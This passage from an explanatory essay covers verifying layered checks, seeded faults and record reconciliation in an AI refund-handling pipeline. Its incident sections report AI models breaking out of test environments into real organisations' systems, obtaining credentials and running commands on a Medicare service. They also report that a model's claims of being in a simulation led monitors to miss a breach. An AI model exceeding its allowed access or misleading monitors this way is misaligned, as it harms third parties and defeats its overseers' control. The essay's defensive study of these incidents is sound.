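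The shop also hears more about some mistakes than others. An honest customer will complain if the shop refuses her refund, but the mixer's buyer, who received $360 too much, may say nothing. The people who maintain the checks therefore hear mostly about false alarms, and their repairs will tend to loosen the checks.

### Why the records look normal

Suppose the shop stores the result of its duplicate-refund rule in a field called `duplicate_found`, which starts as "no". If the rule never runs, the field still contains "no", the same value as when the rule runs and finds no duplicate. If the field instead started as "did not run" and changed only when the rule finished, it would distinguish the two cases.

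A check can also run without being able to fail. If a database move leaves the table of past refunds empty, the duplicate rule will find no matches and pass every refund. Mei and Douglas found a similar case in their mathematical pipeline. One translated statement listed the zeros of a function in order of their real parts, although the reference work orders them by absolute value. This made the statement's assumptions contradictory. Any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions, so the proof passed the computer's check but proved nothing. The AI judges had also accepted the statement as a faithful translation.

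Removing a check reduces the number of faults the shop knows about. In the 1,000-refund example, the two checks together stop 47 faulty refunds, and the shop pays 3. Without validation, the supervisor stops 35, and the shop pays 15. The count of detected faults falls by about a quarter, so a manager who sees only that count may conclude that the agent has improved.

When one check fails, the results of the other show little sign of it. If the supervisor stops reading and approves everything, validation still rejects the same 59 refunds, because it runs before her review. If validation fails, she rejects 35 faulty refunds rather than 7, so she appears more useful.

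An approval in the log shows that the reviewer clicked a button, but not whether she looked at the photograph. AWS advises recording the reviewer's identity, her reason and the time of each decision. A specific reason, such as "crack visible in the jug", is better evidence of a judgement than "OK". An approval two seconds after the refund opened was almost certainly careless, but one after two minutes may have been careless too.

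A correct warning can leave a normal-looking record if a human reviewer mistakenly dismisses it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports this problem in the review of its training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models learn. Automated monitors flagged some flawed environments, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

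Finally, the harm may appear late and in someone else's records. If the shop refunds an order twice on Monday, the loss may first show up in the accounts department's month-end figures, mixed with returned goods and bank fees. The accountant sees that refunds were high but has no reason to suspect the duplicate rule.

### What approvals can and cannot show

The 97% approval rate that Anthropic reports for permission prompts in Claude Code would fit very different situations:

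| Share of requests that are faulty | Faulty requests refused | Sound requests refused | Approval rate | Faulty requests approved per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 0% | 97% | 0 |
| 10% | 30% | 0% | 97% | 70 |
| 10% | 3% | 3% | 97% | 97 |

In the bottom row, the reviewer refuses three requests in every hundred without regard to what they contain.

A long run without any rejections is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that one refund in 1,000 is faulty, and that an attentive supervisor catches 70% of the faulty ones and never refuses a sound one. She then rejects 0.07% of refunds. The chance that she approves *n* refunds in a row is

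(1 − 0.001 × 0.7)ⁿ

This chance falls below 5% only when *n* reaches ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9993, or about 4,300. At 100 refunds a day, the shop would wait about six weeks before the lack of rejections was evidence, at the usual 5% level, that she had stopped reviewing. About four faulty refunds would reach her in that time, and the shop would pay all of them if she had stopped.

Even then, another explanation could be that the agent improved. If faults had become half as common, an attentive supervisor would have a 22% chance of approving 4,300 refunds in a row.

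The more often a check rejects refunds, the sooner an interruption becomes noticeable. If the supervisor also refused 1% of sound refunds, about 280 approvals in a row would be suspicious. Validation rejects 59 of every 1,000 refunds, so 50 passes in a row would be suspicious. An alert for missing rejections therefore works well for an automated check that rejects refunds often, but badly for a careful reviewer who rarely sees a faulty one. It also can't detect a reviewer who refuses a few refunds at random.

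### Two breaches that took months to find

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The incident led Anthropic and OpenAI to search their old records, and each found earlier breaches of other organisations' systems. Both cases involved missing safeguards and slow detection. There is no evidence in either case that a person approved an action before software had checked it, so they are not examples of a reversed order.

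Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) was published on 30 July and covers incidents dating back to April. Anthropic was testing whether its Claude models could break into a simulated network and retrieve secret information. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the environment of Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, had left access open. The models reached the internet and broke into the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and reached several hundred rows of production data.

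Anthropic names several checks that could have prevented the breaches or revealed them sooner:

- Careful validation of every internet access path before the tests began.
- Monitoring of the test logs in real time.
- A more thorough review of transcripts or network logs, by Anthropic or Irregular.

Anthropic had left off the safeguards it applies to released models because it wanted to measure what the models could do, which made the sealed environment especially important. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on that single layer of protection. It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

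The evidence was easy to find once Anthropic looked for it. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, found suspicious transcripts the same day and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest breach had gone unnoticed for at least twelve weeks, and the two victims that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything either.

The search missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic discovered in August while preparing records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. They contained a fourth breach, which Anthropic dates to January 2026, meaning it had gone unnoticed for at least six months. A search that finds nothing is reassuring only about the records it covered, so the shop should always compare the number of refunds searched with the number paid.

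The Australian breach happened while OpenAI was training and evaluating a model. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admits that its models accessed Australian government websites in unauthorised ways. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), one experimental model was supposed to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions using published statistics. Instead, it gained non-public access to a service that reports Medicare statistics, where it ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files. OpenAI never intended to release this model and ran it without the full set of safeguards used in its public products. OpenAI reviewed the incident and found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

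The breach took place on 18 June in the United States, which was already 19 June in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament:

| Australian date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the breach internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
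| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline | 88 |

Late detection accounts for 54 of the 88 days. For most of the rest, OpenAI knew about the breach but had not told the agency. Better monitoring would have shortened only the delay in detection. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since promised extra monitoring during training and immediate notice to anyone affected. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that the company had learned to inform people even when its information was incomplete.

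Early information can also be wrong. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence of access to credentials, and a briefing for the responsible minister repeated this eight days later. But IT-Online reports that, according to OpenAI's fuller account, the model retrieved credentials, among other things. A shop that reports a payment fault to its bank should therefore date each finding and send corrections to everyone who received the earlier version.

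### Comparing payments with the records

To find refunds that skipped a check, the shop should start from the payment service's list of refunds. That list includes refunds issued by forgotten code outside the pipeline, which a search starting from the approvals would miss. For each refund, a nightly program can look up the validation results and the approval with the same fingerprint.

| What the program finds | Likely explanation |
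|---|---|
| A payment with no approval | Some code can pay without going through `execute` |
| An approval for the same order but a different fingerprint | The refund changed after approval |
| An approval but no result from one of the required checks | The check crashed, or an exemption skipped it |
| A check that finished after the payment | The check runs in parallel and isn't a gate |
| An approval from before the final validation | Human review came first, or the agent corrected the refund afterwards |
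| An approval with no payment | The approval expired, or the payment failed |

Matching by order number isn't enough, because it would have missed the $400 mixer refund. An emergency override needs its own type of record, or the program will report every override as a missing check.

The log should show the last automatic edit, the end of validation, the approval and the start of the payment, in that order. The program needs the time each check finished, because a parallel check can start before a payment and end after it. Clocks on different machines may differ by a few seconds. To avoid false reports, each step can write to the same database before the next begins, and the database can number the entries.

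An agent's explanation of its actions is a poor substitute for these records. In July, Anthropic attributed the breaches mainly to operational failures, partly because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. Further tests suggested that the models' reasoning had been biased toward continuing the task. The nightly program should therefore compare payments with check results and ignore the agent's summary.

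This comparison can show that every check ran in the right order, but not whether any check would have stopped a bad refund.

### Switching off each check in a test copy

The shop can test whether its checks are really gates in a copy of the pipeline with a fake payment service:

1. Send a sound refund with every check switched on, and confirm that the fake service pays it. Without this step, a broken pipeline that never pays anything would pass the whole test.
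2. Switch off one check and send another sound refund. The pipeline should not pay it, and someone should receive an alert.
3. Switch the check back on and repeat step 2 for each of the others, including human approval.
4. Make each check crash, time out and return an empty answer in turn. The result should be the same as in step 2.

Testing five checks with four ways to fail each takes 20 short runs after the initial one. If the fake service pays a refund while the duplicate rule is off, the rule wasn't a gate. Software can repeat the runs after every upgrade, when default settings are most likely to have changed.

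This test would miss a check that always passes, because the pipeline still stops when that check is missing. Mei and Douglas test for this problem in proofs. Their software replaces the statement to be proved with a meaningless placeholder and checks whether the proof still passes. If it does, the proof never depended on the statement, and the most likely reason is a contradiction in the assumptions. This is how they caught the faulty statement about zeros. The shop can run a similar test by giving the duplicate rule an order the shop has already refunded. If the rule passes a second refund, it isn't using the order's history.

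Anthropic now asks for a comparable test of the barrier around its cybersecurity evaluations. Before an evaluation begins, the people running it should verify that the environment is sealed. They should also have the model try to escape under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, and instruct it to stop and report if it succeeds. In the earlier tests, nobody had noticed that internet access was available, although the prompt claimed there was none.

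### Seeding faults at each layer

To measure how many faults a check catches, the shop can put known bad refunds in the queue and count how many the check stops. Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, she sees a message that the threat was artificial. The software records whether she found it, and a miss puts nobody in danger because the weapon exists only on the screen.

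Anthropic's experiment with paid testers was also a form of seeding, in which only the text of a prompt changed. The shop shouldn't copy this method directly in its live pipeline, because the screen could then show the supervisor one refund while the pipeline holds another, which is the fault the fingerprint is meant to prevent. A safer seed is a complete refund with its own fingerprint, for an invented customer who has no payment card. `execute` should refuse every fingerprint on a separate list of seeds, and refuse all refunds if it can't read the list. The shop should try this in the test copy before it puts any seed in the live queue.

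Each layer needs its own seeds. A duplicate refund tests the duplicate rule but not the supervisor, because she should never see it. Her seeds have to pass validation, so they should contain faults that the rules can't detect, such as a photograph of a different model of blender. If the shop seeded only the start of the pipeline and counted only the final result, strong validation could hide the fact that the supervisor was approving everything.

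Past errors are a good source of seeds. Mei and Douglas based some of their deliberately wrong statements on the kinds of mistake their agents had made before. Anthropic used its own breaches to test its newer safeguards. Its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and the classifier from Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents. A new set of monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the incident involving its model Mythos 5, because they too accepted the model's claims to be in a simulation. An invented example might not have exposed that weakness.

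The shop should also keep some seeds secret from the people who maintain the checks, who might otherwise repair only the faults they have seen. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, did this when it tested auto mode by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared one set of successful attacks with Anthropic and held back another. After Anthropic's repairs, the classifier caught about half of the held-back attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The repairs worked beyond the shared examples, but they also caused new misses that the shared set alone might not have revealed.

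Suppose the supervisor catches 28 of 40 seeded faults, or 70%. With so few seeds, her true catch rate could be quite different. Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% interval of

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is 0.70, n is 40 and z is 1.96. The result is about 55% to 82%. In the earlier example, the shop would save money by having her review first if rare faults had reduced her catch rate from 70% to below about 55%, so 40 seeds can barely settle that question. An interval of about five percentage points on either side would take roughly 320 seeds.

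Far fewer seeded faults are enough to show that review has stopped. An attentive supervisor who catches 70% of them would miss three in a row only 2.7% of the time, so three such misses are stronger evidence that review has stopped than 4,300 ordinary approvals.

Seeding can also change the performance it measures. If the shop adds 40 seeds to the 941 refunds that reach the supervisor, faults rise from about 1% of her queue to 5%. People tend to miss fewer faults when faults are more common, so her score might be better than her usual performance. Spreading the 40 seeds over 20,000 refunds adds only 0.2 percentage points to the share of faults, but the result takes much longer to arrive. Some shops may prefer to seed at a high rate permanently and benefit from the reviewer's extra attention, but the score is then valid only while the seeding continues.

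### Costs and ethics of seeding

At $2 a review, 40 seeds cost $80 of the supervisor's time. Building the seeds and making sure they can't take effect costs more. The shop also has to remove them from its fault counts, accounts and customer statistics. On a busy day, reviewing 40 seeds would take 80 minutes while real customers wait, so the shop should pause seeding when the queue is long.

Seeding deceives employees, if only briefly. The supervisor should know that the shop uses seeds and why, but not when they will appear. Anthropic's testers knew about as much. Soon after she decides on a seeded refund, the shop should tell her it was a seed, so that she doesn't contact an invented customer or worry about money that never left the account.

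The scores are a poor basis for discipline. If two equally good supervisors each review 40 seeds, their scores will differ by at least ten percentage points about two times in five. A low score may also reflect a long queue or a screen that lacks the necessary information. Anthropic describes its investigation of the July incidents as blameless, and the same approach would suit seeding. If supervisors expect punishment for missing a seed, they may protect themselves by refusing doubtful refunds, which would deny some honest customers their money. The shop should watch the false alarm rate as closely as the catch rate.

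Seeds should never use a real customer's record, because a rejected seed could leave a false suspicion of fraud in the customer's file. The shop also should not send seeds into someone else's queue. A fake vulnerability report to curl, for example, would have taken up hours of its volunteers' time without their consent.

### A second review of approved refunds

Seeds test only for faults that someone thought to create. To find others, a second reviewer can examine a random sample of paid refunds, including those that a rule approved without human review. She shouldn't see the first reviewer's reasons, which might persuade her to make the same mistake.

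If she examines 300 refunds and finds no faults, probably fewer than 1% of paid refunds are faulty, because a higher rate would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. If she misses 30% of faults, the limit rises to about 1.4%. The sample costs $600, so the shop might spread it over several months.

A sample of approved refunds estimates what share of them is faulty, while seeds estimate what share of faulty refunds a check misses. In one of Mei and Douglas's tests, the checks accepted 105 statements, of which 5, or 4.8%, were wrong. But the test contained 289 wrong statements in all, so the miss rate was only 1.7%. The first figure depends heavily on how many bad items enter the pipeline. It would be far lower for the shop, where only 5% of proposed refunds are faulty, even if its checks were no better.

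Random samples are also bad at finding rare but serious failures. Anthropic's three July incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs in its first search. A random 1% sample of those runs would have had a 6% chance of including any of the six, and a 10% sample would have missed them all about half the time. For events that should never happen, a program has to search every record. A sealed test should contain no contact with the outside internet, so in a later, wider search Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts for signs such as public web addresses, then had Claude examine the 9.2 million it flagged. The shop can likewise search every order for refunds, replacements and credits that together exceed the price the customer paid.
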